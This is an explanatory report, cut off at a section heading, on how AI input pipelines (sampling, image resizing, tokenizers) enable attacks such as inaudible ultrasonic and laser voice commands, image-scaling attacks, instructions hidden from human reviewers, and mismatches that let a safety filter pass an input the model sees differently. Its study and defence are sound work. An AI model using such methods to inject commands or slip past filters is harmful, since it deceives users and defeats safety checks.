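# How sensors, resizing, codecs and tokenizers expose AI systems to adversarial inputs

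## What happens to an input before a model processes it

The front end of an AI system is everything that handles an input before it reaches the model. It includes the microphone or camera that records the input, the filters and converters that turn the recording into numbers, the software that resizes or compresses those numbers, and the tokenizer that splits text into units from a fixed list. The model receives only what the front end produces, and nearly every component discards some information, usually for ordinary reasons such as saving storage, time or money.

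Security researchers were late to study these components. In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues observed that researchers had written much about attacks against learning algorithms but little about the steps that come before them. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, 2023) groups image scaling with text steps such as tokenization and lowercasing, and describes them all as a new attack surface, a set of points where an attacker can interfere.

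In this report, the presentation view is the version of an input that a person sees, hears or reads, and the model view is the data the model receives from the front end. The two differ even when nobody intends harm. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, point out that the people who write the correct answers for visual tests look at the full-resolution image, while the model receives a preprocessed tensor (an array of numbers). A wrong answer that looks like bad reasoning may therefore result from a detail missing from the tensor. The presentation view also has its own front end, because screens resize pictures, loudspeakers alter sound, and human hearing stops at roughly 20 kHz (20,000 vibrations per second).

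### A spoken request

Suppose someone speaks a request to a phone. The sound moves a thin membrane in the microphone, which produces a voltage that follows the air pressure, and an amplifier enlarges that voltage. Ideally, the outputs of the microphone and amplifier are strictly proportional to their inputs. Any departure from this, called a nonlinearity, makes the device produce frequencies absent from its input, so a microphone can record speech that nobody in the room heard. A low-pass filter then removes high frequencies, and an analogue-to-digital converter measures the voltage at regular intervals, recording nothing in between. The number of measurements per second is the sampling rate.

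Under one condition this costs nothing. According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, which Quiring and colleagues use as the starting point of their analysis, the samples suffice to reconstruct a signal only if

f_s ≥ 2 · f_max

where f_s is the sampling rate and f_max the highest frequency in the signal. Many speech models work at 16 kHz, or 16,000 measurements per second, so their ceiling is 8 kHz. Now take a pure tone at 9 kHz. Measurement number n happens n/16,000 seconds after the start, and the value at that moment is

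cos(2π · 9n/16) = cos(2πn − 2π · 7n/16) = cos(2π · 7n/16)

The last step works because n full turns of a circle don't change the value. The right-hand side is a 7 kHz tone. Both tones give the same measurements at every n (starting with 1, −0.92 and 0.71), so the recording contains a 7 kHz tone that wasn't in the room. This false low-frequency pattern, caused by sampling too coarsely, is called aliasing. By the same arithmetic, any tone at a frequency f between 8 and 16 kHz appears in the recording at 16 − f kHz.

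After sampling, no later step can distinguish the false 7 kHz tone from a real one, so the low-pass filter has to act before sampling. Engineers call this an anti-aliasing filter, and it removes the 9 kHz tone. But real filters weaken frequencies gradually around the cut-off, so a designer either lets some aliasing through or gives up part of the useful band. Many devices sample faster than the theorem requires to leave room for this gradual drop.

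The same problem can occur in software. A phone may record at 48 kHz, where a 9 kHz tone is well below the 24 kHz limit. A resampler then reduces the recording to 16 kHz. If it only keeps every third measurement, the false 7 kHz tone appears even though the microphone recorded the sound correctly. A competent resampler prevents this by applying a digital low-pass filter first. A codec, a method for compressing and decompressing sound, may also remove detail that listeners rarely miss.

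The next steps depend on the model, but recent designs are similar. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that resamples speech to 16 kHz and converts it to a mel spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands. Each column covers 25 milliseconds, and a new column starts every 10 milliseconds. The bands are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly matching human hearing. The conversion discards phase (the exact alignment of the waves) and differences between frequencies that share a band. A trained encoder then condenses every sixteen columns into one vector (a list of numbers), so the language model receives one vector for about every 160 milliseconds of speech.

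Other developers start from the same features but represent the audio at different rates. The model in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) gets one vector every 80 milliseconds. The one in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) works at 40-millisecond intervals and represents sound as both continuous vectors and discrete tokens. Google's *Audio understanding* gives a rate of 32 tokens per second for Gemini models and notes that the service merges multi-channel recordings into a single channel, which removes any cue about whether a voice came from the left or the right.

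A model without a separate audio encoder still depends on earlier processing of the sound. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model whose developers discarded the encoder and fed in what they call raw audio. That audio is still sampled at 16 kHz and split into 40-millisecond chunks of 640 numbers each. It therefore can't represent frequencies above 8 kHz, and a filter is needed to remove them before sampling.

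### A photograph

A camera samples in space instead of time. Its lens focuses light onto a grid of light-sensitive cells, and each cell records one value. Fine regular patterns can alias here too. For example, a brick wall photographed from far away may show broad wavy bands, called moiré, that are not on the wall. Many cameras have an optical filter that blurs the image slightly to prevent this. The camera's software then usually saves the picture as a JPEG, which drops fine detail to make the file smaller.

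The service that hosts the model makes further changes. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide for its commercial Claude models, describes several. The service passes on no metadata, so the date and place stored in a photo file do not reach the model. It uses only the first frame of an animation. It shrinks any picture that exceeds the model's limits, then divides the result into blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, each counted as one visual token. A picture of 3840 × 2160 pixels is reduced to 2576 × 1449 on newer Claude models and to 1456 × 819 on the others. The smaller version has about one-seventh as many pixels as the original.

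Users can easily misjudge when a service will shrink an image. Anthropic's guide *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of a scanned A4 page of 1075 × 1520 pixels. The standard models accept edges of up to 1,568 pixels, so the page is within that limit, but it would take 39 × 55 = 2,145 blocks and the maximum is 1,568. The service therefore reduces the page to 924 × 1307 pixels and adds an empty strip at the bottom to bring the height to a multiple of 28. OpenAI also resizes images according to the model and the chosen level of detail before it applies a limit on the number of patches. The encoder-free Gemma model takes patches of 48 × 48 pixels.

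Resizing itself is a weighted average. For a single row of pixels s, Quiring and colleagues write each pixel d_p of the smaller row as

d_p = Σ_u w(pβ − u) · s_u

Here β is the scaling ratio, the source width divided by the new width. Output pixel p corresponds to position pβ in the source row, and the kernel w weights each source pixel u according to its distance from that position. The kernel width is the number of neighbouring pixels that get nonzero weight. Two-dimensional resizing does this along the rows and then along the columns.

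At a scaling ratio of 4, software reduces each stretch of four pixels to one. If their brightness values are 200, 200, 200 and 40, a kernel four pixels wide with equal weights produces 160, so the dark pixel affects the result in proportion to its size. This averaging acts as a low-pass filter. Nearest-neighbour scaling uses a kernel one pixel wide and does no filtering. It copies a single pixel and ignores the rest, giving either 200 or 40 depending on where the kernel lands. When the kernel width is smaller than the scaling ratio, some source pixels have no influence on the result. Image-scaling attacks exploit this to make a picture turn into a different one when software shrinks it.

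Preprocessing choices affect a model's behaviour even without an attacker. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome (2026)* reports an experiment on how much the answers of two vision-language models (language models that also take images) depend on whether the same evidence comes as text or as a picture. The researchers changed only the image preprocessing and left the models' weights alone. They gave Qwen2.5-VL the 336 × 336 views that LLaVA-v1.6 normally gets, and gave LLaVA images resized by Qwen's rule. With LLaVA's preprocessing, Qwen reproduced LLaVA's pattern despite having different weights and training. The researchers treat preprocessing as one factor among several, and their set-up could not show which later components it interacts with. A cleaner test would train matched models that differ only in preprocessing.

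### A sentence

Typed text is digital from the start. The computer stores each character as a Unicode number, encoded in one or more bytes. If an application passes on only the text, font, colour and layout are lost. Older language systems discarded more information. Quiring lists lowercasing, removing very common words, and stemming, which cuts words back to a root.

The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often pieces of words. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding or a similar method. Philip Gage published byte-pair encoding in 1994 as a way to compress data, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich et al., 2015) adapted it to split words. The adapted version starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a training text, and joins the most frequent pair into a new vocabulary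 entry. It repeats this a set number of times, and that number is the only setting to choose.

In a toy example, the training text contains "see" six times, "need" four times, "seed" three times and "feed" once. The starting vocabulary is the five letters d, e, f, n and s. Three merges follow.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + e | 14 | ee |
| 2 | s + ee | 9 | see |
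| 3 | ee + d | 5 | eed |

The vocabulary now has eight entries, five letters plus three merges. (Sennrich and colleagues also add an end-of-word symbol, omitted here.) To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. "See" becomes one token. "Seed" becomes see + d, because the second merge joins its first three letters before the third merge can apply, while "need" becomes n + eed. With the entries numbered in order, the model receives 7, 1 for "seed" and 4, 8 for "need". A reader can see that the words share three letters, but the numbers don't show it. The vocabulary would also allow "seed" as s + eed. The tokenizer never produces that split, but someone who controls the token numbers could supply it.

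Developers set the merges before they train the model and don't change them afterwards. In *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task* (2017), the University of Maryland team described this step as preprocessing. It computed the merges once on one training set and applied them to all the others. Current vocabularies are far larger than the toy one. The Qwen Team expanded its vocabulary from 150,000 to 250,000 entries, which made encoding 10 to 60 per cent more efficient in most languages. Its vocabulary starts from bytes instead of letters, so it can encode any text. The Gemma 4 vocabulary has 262,000 entries. In vocabularies this large, some entries may hardly occur in the model's training data, and these can become glitch tokens, which trigger odd behaviour.

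A token number is an arbitrary label, so the model uses it to look up an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training that represents that vocabulary entry in all further computation. The *LFM2 Technical Report* describes a system in which each embedding has 2,048 numbers. The system's audio encoder outputs vectors of the same length, and the language model processes them the same way it processes the embeddings of text tokens.

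### Three kinds of fault

Between the presentation view and the model view, things can go wrong in three ways.

An input can reach the model with content that no person perceived. The 7 kHz tone above is a harmless example, while inaudible voice commands and pictures that change when software shrinks them are designed deliberately. Text can also carry differences that readers don't see, because letters from different alphabets can look identical but have different Unicode numbers. Cakiroglu and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that two strings that look the same on screen can produce different token sequences.

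Preprocessing can also remove content that a person saw. Anthropic warns developers that resizing may make text in an image less legible, and only the first frame of an animation reaches the model. These losses are easy to overlook because a model will often answer even when the small print is missing. As an extreme case, Cakiroglu and colleagues built pairs of visibly different images that have opposite correct answers but reach the model as identical data.

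Finally, two components can process different versions of the same input. Newer Claude models receive a 1920 × 1080 screenshot unchanged, while standard ones receive it resized to 1456 × 819. If a button is in the exact centre, a standard model will place it at about (728, 410). Software that clicks on those coordinates on the original screen will miss the centre by 232 pixels horizontally and about 130 vertically. Anthropic offers a setting that rejects oversized images instead of shrinking them, which produces an error rather than an unnoticed mismatch. A mismatch is more serious when one of the components is a safety filter, because a filter with its own resizer or tokenizer may approve one version of an input while the model processes another.

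Cameras and other sensors have similar faults. In *Invisible Perturbations* (2021), Sayles, Hooda and colleagues lit objects with a light that flickered too fast for people to notice. A camera that records its image row by row captured the flicker as stripes, which caused image classifiers to misclassify the objects.

Attacks on preprocessing differ from the better-known adversarial examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The modification usually exploits the model's learned weights. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) traces many such weaknesses to pre-trained vision encoders. A change too small for people to notice shifts the encoder's output,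 and the error spreads into the generated text. The model receives roughly the picture a person sees but processes it incorrectly. In an image-scaling attack, the model may describe its input correctly, but resizing has already turned that input into a different picture. Quiring and colleagues conclude that such attacks would work even on a network fully resistant to adversarial examples.

The distinction between front-end faults and adversarial examples matters for defence. Vassilev and colleagues observe that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptography can offer, and that most defences are adopted only because they appear to work. A resizing algorithm is a short, fixed formula, so Quiring and colleagues could analyse it completely. They were optimistic that the same approach would succeed for other kinds of preprocessing. That optimism is harder to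 extend to newer systems whose codecs are themselves neural networks, because a front-end fault is then hard to distinguish from an adversarial example.

### Attackers and what they know

A claim that a system is secure only makes sense relative to a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, can do and knows. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish between the aims of disrupting a service, making it produce wrong results and extracting private information. For generative systems, they add getting around restrictions on use. Some attackers can control training data, while others can only send queries. In front-end attacks, the attacker usually controls some input, such as a sound in a room or an image on a web page.

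A white-box attacker knows the system fully, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its inner workings and can only use it as a customer would. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two. White-box tests show how a defence holds up in the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues also count adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust to it, as white-box.

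These categories describe knowledge of the whole system and don't quite fit front ends. An image-scaling attack requires knowing the scaling algorithm and the output size, but nothing about the model. Common software libraries offer only a handful of algorithms, and some vendors publish their size rules because developers need them to place coordinates correctly. An attacker with black-box access to a model may therefore have close to white-box knowledge of its front end. Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's own definition of success. These rates are seldom directly comparable, because one study may count any wrong answer and another only a specific command carried out.

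Attacks on language models often aim at prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that a model processes so that it follows them instead of its user. This works because the application joins trusted instructions and untrusted material into one input. Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection by this joining, and call it indirect when the instructions come through an outside resource, such as a web page, rather than from the person typing. Many injected instructions are visible to anyone who opens the page, but a front-end fault can hide them from a person who checks the page or picture before giving it to the model.

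## How a microphone can record speech that nobody hears

Phones and smart speakers mostly use MEMS (micro-electro-mechanical systems) microphones, which are chips with tiny moving parts. Sound bends a thin diaphragm next to a fixed plate, and a circuit turns the changing gap into a voltage. After amplification, a low-pass filter removes everything above roughly 20 kHz, and the digitiser (analogue-to-digital converter) typically takes 44,100 measurements per second. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) showed experimentally that these devices can receive voices sent as ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear and which the filter should remove. According to the paper, earlier work had considered this impossible. It is possible because the filter comes after the diaphragm and amplifier.

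### Why the filter acts too late

Microphones and amplifiers are slightly nonlinear. For an incoming signal s, the standard model of their output is

output = A·s + B·s² + …

A is the ordinary gain. B, which is normally much smaller, is the strength of the squared term, which produces the new frequencies. The dots stand for higher powers of s.

Take two steady tones at 30 and 31 kHz, both inaudible. With time t in milliseconds, the input is

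s = cos(2π·30t) + cos(2π·31t)

Squaring this gives the square of each cosine plus twice their product. Two standard identities simplify the result: cos²x = ½ + ½cos 2x, and 2 cos x cos y = cos(x − y) + cos(x + y). Therefore

s² = 1 + cos(2π·1t) + ½cos(2π·60t) + cos(2π·61t) + ½cos(2π·62t)

| Part of the output | Frequency | Strength | At a 20 kHz low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tones | 30 and 31 kHz | A each | Stopped |
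| Doubled tones | 60 and 62 kHz | B/2 each | Stopped |
| Sum tone | 61 kHz | B | Stopped |
| Difference tone | 1 kHz | B | Passes |
| Constant voltage | 0 | B | Passes, but a capacitor blocks it |

There was no 1 kHz tone in the room for anyone to hear. The nonlinear part creates this difference tone from ultrasound as a real voltage, which the filter passes like any other 1 kHz tone. Unlike aliasing, this happens before the filter, so neither a steeper filter in the same position nor faster sampling would help. A filter can prevent the fault only if it keeps ultrasound from reaching the nonlinear part.

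Together, the two tones behave like a single ultrasonic tone whose strength rises and falls 1,000 times per second, and squaring turns that rise and fall into a signal at an audible frequency. If the ultrasound's strength instead follows the waveform of a spoken sentence, the microphone's output contains a somewhat distorted version of that sentence.

The squared term also limits an attacker's range. In open air, doubling the distance roughly halves the amplitude of any sound, and halving the ultrasound's amplitude cuts the difference tone to a quarter. The false speech therefore fades much faster with distance than real speech would. Air also absorbs ultrasound more strongly than it absorbs audible sound.

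### DolphinAttack

In 2017 Zhang and colleagues tried inaudible commands on 16 models of phone, tablet, computer, watch, smart speaker and car. The devices ran seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana. The researchers tested activation and recognition separately. In the activation test, the assistant had to respond to its wake phrase, such as "Hey Siri". In the recognition test, they woke the assistant by hand and then played a command, such as one to call a number or switch on airplane mode. They counted a success only if the assistant got every word right. Recognition worked on every model except the iPhone 6 Plus.

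| Device | Greatest distance for a command | Greatest distance for the wake phrase |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| ThinkPad T440p | 58 cm | 8 cm |
| Galaxy S6 edge | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | 10 cm | Not applicable |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Failed | 2 cm |

For eight of the 15 models on which recognition worked, the maximum distance was 31 centimetres or less. With Siri alone, it ranged from 4 centimetres on an iPhone 6s to 175 on an iPhone 4s. The researchers concluded that success depended heavily on the audio hardware and less on the recognition software, as expected, since the fault occurs before the sound becomes digital.

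The researchers measured these distances under favourable conditions, using a laboratory signal generator and a specialised ultrasonic loudspeaker aimed at whichever of the device's microphones responded best. The room was fairly quiet, at about 55 decibels. When they played recorded street noise (75 to 85 decibels) around an Apple Watch, the wake phrase still worked 90 per cent of the time, but the command to turn on airplane mode worked only 30 per cent of the time. Longer commands failed more often because a single wrong word could make the whole command fail. A portable version built around a phone worked at 2 centimetres, or 27 centimetres with an added amplifier.

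Zhang and colleagues proposed two hardware fixes that would act early enough to address the cause. Manufacturers could design microphones that suppress ultrasound, or add a circuit before the low-pass filter to detect and subtract commands carried on ultrasound. The researchers built neither, but they cited the iPhone 6 Plus as evidence that a microphone can resist such commands.

They tested a software remedy. False speech differed from a normal recording in parts of its spectrum, and a simple classifier trained on ten clips sorted the remaining 14 correctly. That result shows only that a difference exists, because every clip contained the same two words in a synthetic voice and no attacker was trying to hide the difference.

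### Ordinary loudspeakers

DolphinAttack required someone to bring an ultrasonic loudspeaker close to the target. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) showed that the victim's own loudspeaker could play the attack signal instead. Consumer loudspeakers can't produce true ultrasound well, but they can produce near-ultrasound, the band between about 16 and 22 kHz, where most adults hear very little. An attacker could hide such a signal in an app, a web page or a video's soundtrack, and so would not have to be near the device.

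Xia and colleagues tested two versions on 17 devices. In one, a device's loudspeaker plays the signal to its own microphone, which worked on ten devices. In the other, one device plays the signal to another, which worked on all 17 except, again, the iPhone 6 Plus. The greatest distance at which it worked was 4.6 metres. Signals from televisions, laptops and car loudspeakers carried further than those from phones.

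In the single-device version of the attack, the whole command must play before the assistant mutes its loudspeaker or turns it down. The assistant does this soon after it detects the wake phrase, so that it can hear the user better. In repeated trials, the delay was as short as 0.77 seconds. Many short English commands fit into that time, but some commands in other languages were too long.

Assistants also usually reply aloud, which can reveal the attack. The researchers could silence the reply without also silencing the attack only on iPhones, where Siri's voice has a separate volume control. They assumed that the owner was not using the targeted device and that, if the assistant checked who was speaking, the attacker had a suitable recording of the owner's voice. They add in their conference slides that some young children can hear near-ultrasound.

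Lowering the frequency also helps the defender. With true ultrasound, the low-pass filter removes the original signal and leaves only the false speech, so the best evidence of the attack never reaches the digitiser. Much of a near-ultrasonic signal lies below 20 kHz and passes through the filter, so the recording contains both the false speech and its source. Xia and colleagues proposed checking whether the two match. In their simulation, this check caught every attack and raised no false alarms. They could not try it on real assistants because the software was closed.

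### Light on the microphone

More power does not solve the range problem for ultrasound, because loudspeakers are nonlinear too, and an ultrasonic loudspeaker driven hard enough produces an audible trace of the hidden command. Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) report in *Light Commands* that the longest range achieved with ultrasound until then was 7.62 metres, using an array of 61 loudspeakers. They got much further by using a laser instead of sound. When they pointed the laser at a microphone and varied its brightness in step with a recorded voice, the microphone produced the corresponding voltage, as if someone had spoken.

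This fault differs from the one in DolphinAttack. The microphone responds to light, which it was not meant to measure. The light's intensity already varies at the frequencies of speech, so no new frequencies have to arise, and a low-pass filter would not remove the resulting signal.

To find the cause, Sugawara and colleagues opened a microphone and lit its parts one at a time. The signal was strongest when they lit the chip that converts the diaphragm's movement into a voltage, because light causes small currents in semiconductors. When they covered the chip with opaque resin, lighting it no longer produced a signal, but lighting the diaphragm still did. They suspect that the light makes the diaphragm vibrate slightly, and that both effects contribute in an intact microphone.

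The researchers then tested 17 voice-controlled devices. A device counted as vulnerable if it recognised each of four commands three times in a row. All 17 were vulnerable at close range, although in one configuration the researchers left out the fourth command because the assistant never recognised the word "laser". At the power of an ordinary laser pointer, commands reached a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus at 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. Phones and tablets needed a laser about 12 times as strong, and the range was still only 5 to 20 metres. In a more realistic test, the researchers controlled a Google Home from a bell tower 75 metres away. The device was in another building, behind a closed double-glazed window.

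Because the attack uses light, the attacker needs a clear line of sight and careful aim, and an opaque cover over the microphone stops the beam. Recognition also drops sharply beyond a certain distance. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres. An owner nearby may notice the spot of light, the device's indicator lamps or its spoken reply. The researchers showed that infrared light (at 30 centimetres) could make the spot harder to notice, and that a lower volume setting could do the same for the reply.

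What an attacker could do depended on the products connected to the assistant. Smart speakers accepted security-critical commands, such as unlocking a door, in any voice. Phones checked for the owner's voice only in the wake phrase, so the rest of the command could come from someone else. One popular smart lock asked for a PIN but allowed unlimited guesses. The researchers recommended putting light-blocking barriers inside microphones and asking the user a random question before sensitive actions. They also recommended comparing the signals from different microphones, because a narrow light beam strikes only one of them while sound reaches them all. They had not built any of these defences, and they warned that a wide beam might defeat the comparison.

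### What manufacturers have changed

Sugawara and colleagues reported their findings to Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Ford, Tesla, the lock maker August and a large microphone supplier before publishing them in November 2019. A year later, two of the researchers, Rampazzi and Cyr (2020), described the response in a conference talk, also titled *Light Commands*. Vendors had extended voice personalisation, added authorisation controls and multifactor checks, and made it harder to guess PINs. But they reported that many connected devices still acted without any security check, and that light on a single microphone was still enough to control the assistant.

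All the changes on that list restrict what a voice command can do, but they don't alter what the microphone records. They are still useful, because requiring confirmation on a phone screen stops an unwanted purchase whether the command came by ultrasound, by laser or from a visitor. But they protect only the actions that someone has thought to restrict.

There is less evidence on hardware. *Laser-Based Command Injection Attacks on Voice-Controlled Microphone Arrays* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) notes that new devices typically combine the signals of several microphones to pick up speech better at different distances. The devices in the 2020 experiments also had several microphones, but they accepted a command that reached only one. Combining the signals might therefore make a single-beam attack harder, but the paper treats such arrays as a new target for laser attacks, not as a defense.

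One documented hardware change made ultrasonic attacks easier. Xia and colleagues wanted to know why the iPhone 6 Plus had resisted both DolphinAttack and their own attack, so they played it an inaudible tone at rising levels and did the same with an iPhone X. The iPhone X stopped responding in proportion at 73 decibels, while the iPhone 6 Plus stayed linear up to 115. They attribute this to an amplifier with low gain, whose output stays far below its maximum at ordinary sound levels. (The amplifier may not be the only source of the fault, since Zhang and colleagues had found the false tone in the microphone's own output, ahead of the separate preamplifier.)

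The same low gain made the older phone worse at recognising quiet speech. When the researchers played a soft voice from 50 centimetres away, the iPhone 6 Plus woke 10 per cent of the time and recognised none of the commands that followed. The iPhone X and XR woke and recognised the commands every time. Xia and colleagues suggest that Apple may have moved to a higher gain for this reason. Their comparison is a good argument against using low gain as a defence, but it doesn't rule out the kind of microphone Zhang and colleagues had asked for, which would pick up quiet speech well and suppress ultrasound before amplification.

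### Audio language models and sound below hearing

Older assistants matched speech to a limited set of commands. An audio language model takes sound as input and can act on almost anything a person might say. Its recordings come from the same kinds of microphone. *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) delivered inaudible speech to speech-driven language models.

Hearing also has a lower limit, at roughly 20 Hz. Sound below this limit can enter a recording without any nonlinearity, because it is already below the low-pass filter's cut-off. In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (August 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined whether such sound can make audio language models perform worse. They did not aim to give the models commands.

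The researchers prepared one low-frequency waveform using Qwen2.5-Omni and tested it unchanged on six models: four open-weight models, GPT-audio-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash. The tasks were answering questions about audio, transcribing speech, translating it and naming the emotion in a voice. Each dataset supplied 100 test items, except the question-answering set, which supplied 100 for each of its three categories. For comparison, they also tested random noise with the same average energy and pattern of pauses as the waveform. Performance fell most on the emotion task.

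| Model | Clean audio | Plain noise | Low-frequency sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepAudio2 Mini | 75% | 12% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47% | 12% | 8% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 40% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29% | 12% | 8% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| GPT-audio-mini | 9% | 2% | 0% |

The headline loss of 67 percentage points comes from StepAudio2, whose score fell from 75 to 8 per cent. Plain noise lowered the same model's score to 12 per cent, a loss of 63 points. The test used 100 recordings, so the two conditions differ by four answers. Some models did poorly even without interference, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of either kind.

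Question answering shows the same pattern more reliably. Across the six models and three categories, low-frequency sound lowered accuracy by an average of 13.1 points and plain noise by 11.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. Recordings of natural, mechanical and human noise lowered it by about as much. In a separate test on Qwen3-Omni, the designed waveform did more harm than plain noise, a single low tone or a steady sweep, so its design may matter in some settings. Mostly, though, the models lost accuracy as they would under any interference of that strength.

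People barely noticed the low-frequency waveform. In the study, 112 student volunteers rated the noise in each clip from 1 (imperceptible) to 7 (highly noticeable). Clips with low-frequency sound averaged 1.33 and clean clips 1.17, while every other kind of interference scored 3.75 or more. However, the volunteers listened through ordinary headphones or loudspeakers, which reproduce very low frequencies weakly, so people might still notice a source powerful enough to produce the same interference in a room.

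The researchers added that interference to the recordings digitally and set its strength as the model received it, so the attack itself involved no loudspeaker, air or microphone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite earlier measurements to argue that physical delivery is possible. Specialised rotary sources have produced sound below 20 Hz that instruments detected kilometres away, and unmodified Samsung phones have recorded the low frequencies of explosions. But the phones' microphones weakened and distorted those frequencies considerably, and a laptop or phone loudspeaker may not be able to produce them at the necessary strength. The experiments show what happens if the interference reaches the model, but not how strong its source would have to be.

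It is also unclear why sound that hardly overlaps with speech does as much damage as noise that covers it. Under interference, the models gave less weight to the audio, and their internal representation of it moved away from the clean version. The researchers say these changes are consistent with the failures, but they don't claim to have found the mechanism.

The defence uses a detector to compare the recording's spectrum with typical clean and disturbed examples. If the recording looks disturbed, the system asks the user to repeat the request. The model then receives both recordings, with an instruction to rely on what is consistent and intelligible across them. Mean accuracy across the six models rose from 28.5 to 46.1 per cent when the second recording was clean, and by less when the interference continued.

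When trained on examples from several datasets, the detector caught at least 97 per cent of disturbed recordings, and between 81 and 100 per cent of its alarms were correct, depending on the dataset. A detector trained only on read speech did worse on the emotional recordings, where about four in ten alarms were false. Besides annoying the user, false alarms can reduce accuracy. When the researchers forced a repeat on clean inputs, most scores barely changed, but Qwen3-Omni's accuracy in question answering fell from 75 to 62 per cent.

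A simpler remedy would be to filter out the low frequencies. Zhang and colleagues tested this and two methods of removing noise from speech, and all three did worse than a clean second recording. The comparison favours re-recording, because the filter had only the disturbed audio to work with, but the result is still puzzling. More than 99.9 per cent of the interference energy lay below 20 Hz, and Xia and colleagues put the range of voice commands at 50 Hz to 6 kHz, so a filter with a cut-off between 20 and 50 Hz should remove nearly all of the interference and leave the speech intact. Zhang and colleagues do not give their filter's cut-off or explain why it recovered less, so a better-chosen filter might solve the problem without asking anyone to repeat themselves.

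## Detecting and filtering inaudible sound

A filter can remove interference below 20 Hz from a recording, but it can't remove a command sent as ultrasound, because the microphone has already converted it to ordinary speech frequencies. Defenders can instead look for by-products of that conversion, compare recordings from several microphones, disrupt the attack inside the microphone, or keep the ultrasound from reaching it.

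### Traces in the recording

LipRead, a detector that Roy, Shen and colleagues described in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2018), works on a recording from a single ordinary microphone. It relies on the fact that the microphone's squared term produces more than the false speech. If v is the voice waveform that the ultrasound carries, the signal that remains after the low-pass filter is proportional to

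1 + 2v + v²

2v is the command, and v² is a by-product that is almost absent when someone speaks in the room. Each harmonic of a voice is a band roughly 20 Hz wide, so v might contain tones at 200 and 210 Hz. Squaring v then produces, among other things, a tone at their difference, 10 Hz. Human voices have almost no energy below 50 Hz, so energy there suggests an attack.

Low-frequency energy alone proved an unreliable sign of an attack, because fans, air conditioners and wind also produce it. An attacker could also make this energy harder to detect by sending a weaker signal, since halving v halves the command but cuts v² to a quarter. LipRead therefore checks whether the low-frequency energy rises and falls with the energy at the voice's fundamental pitch. It also measures how lopsided the waveform is, because v² is never negative and pushes the peaks upward.

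An attacker who knows this could add noise to hide the match, but noise below 50 Hz raises the energy there, which is itself suspicious. To cancel the by-product, the attacker would need to know exactly how the room alters ultrasound and very low frequencies on their way to the microphone. Roy and colleagues tried 4,000 manipulated commands while designing the detector. Two measures did not separate all of them from real speech, so they added the third. They have no proof that a cleverer manipulation would fail, and the method covers only voice commands.

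In the final tests, LipRead caught about 99 per cent of unmanipulated attacks, and about 98 per cent of its alarms were correct. The 98 per cent figure depends on how common attacks are, and the recordings contained seven hours of attacks and five of real commands. If the scored clips had the same proportions, LipRead wrongly flagged roughly 3 per cent of real commands. At that rate, a household that speaks 20 commands a day would get a false alarm about every two days.

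Roy and colleagues also built the 61-loudspeaker array that set the range record for ultrasound attacks. Audible leakage had limited earlier attacks, but spreading the command over many loudspeakers kept the leakage too quiet to hear. An Amazon Echo responded to half of the wake phrases at 7.3 metres. The attack worked through open windows but not closed ones.

At that range the attacker doesn't have to enter the room, so a defence can't depend on someone noticing a visitor or a device. A long-range attack needs several loudspeakers, and Roy and colleagues could detect that the sound came from more than one place. They rejected this as a defence because a short-range attack needs only one loudspeaker, whereas the v² by-product appears with any number of loudspeakers.

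Later researchers have questioned whether the traces look the same on every device. *EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) found the lopsided waveform on a Galaxy S6 Edge+ but not on an iPhone 4S or SE. In *METAGUARDIAN* (2025), Ning, Wang and Tang played one ultrasonic command repeatedly to several recent phones, and LipRead's measures classed it as genuine on an iPhone 14 Pro, a Xiaomi 14 and a Pixel 8 Pro. Both papers propose defences that compete with LipRead, and the second test used a single command, but the results cast doubt on LipRead's claim to work without adjustment for each device.

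Newer detectors handle a wider range of devices. In *Learning Normality is Enough* (2023), Li, Ji and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct normal recordings and treated a poor reconstruction as a sign of attack. They tested it on 383,320 samples from 24 devices. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, it missed 2.23 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.23 per cent of normal recordings. *MicGuard* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) covered sensors, recorders, phones and tablets. Its detector would rank a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine recording about 98 per cent of the time.

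### Differences between microphones

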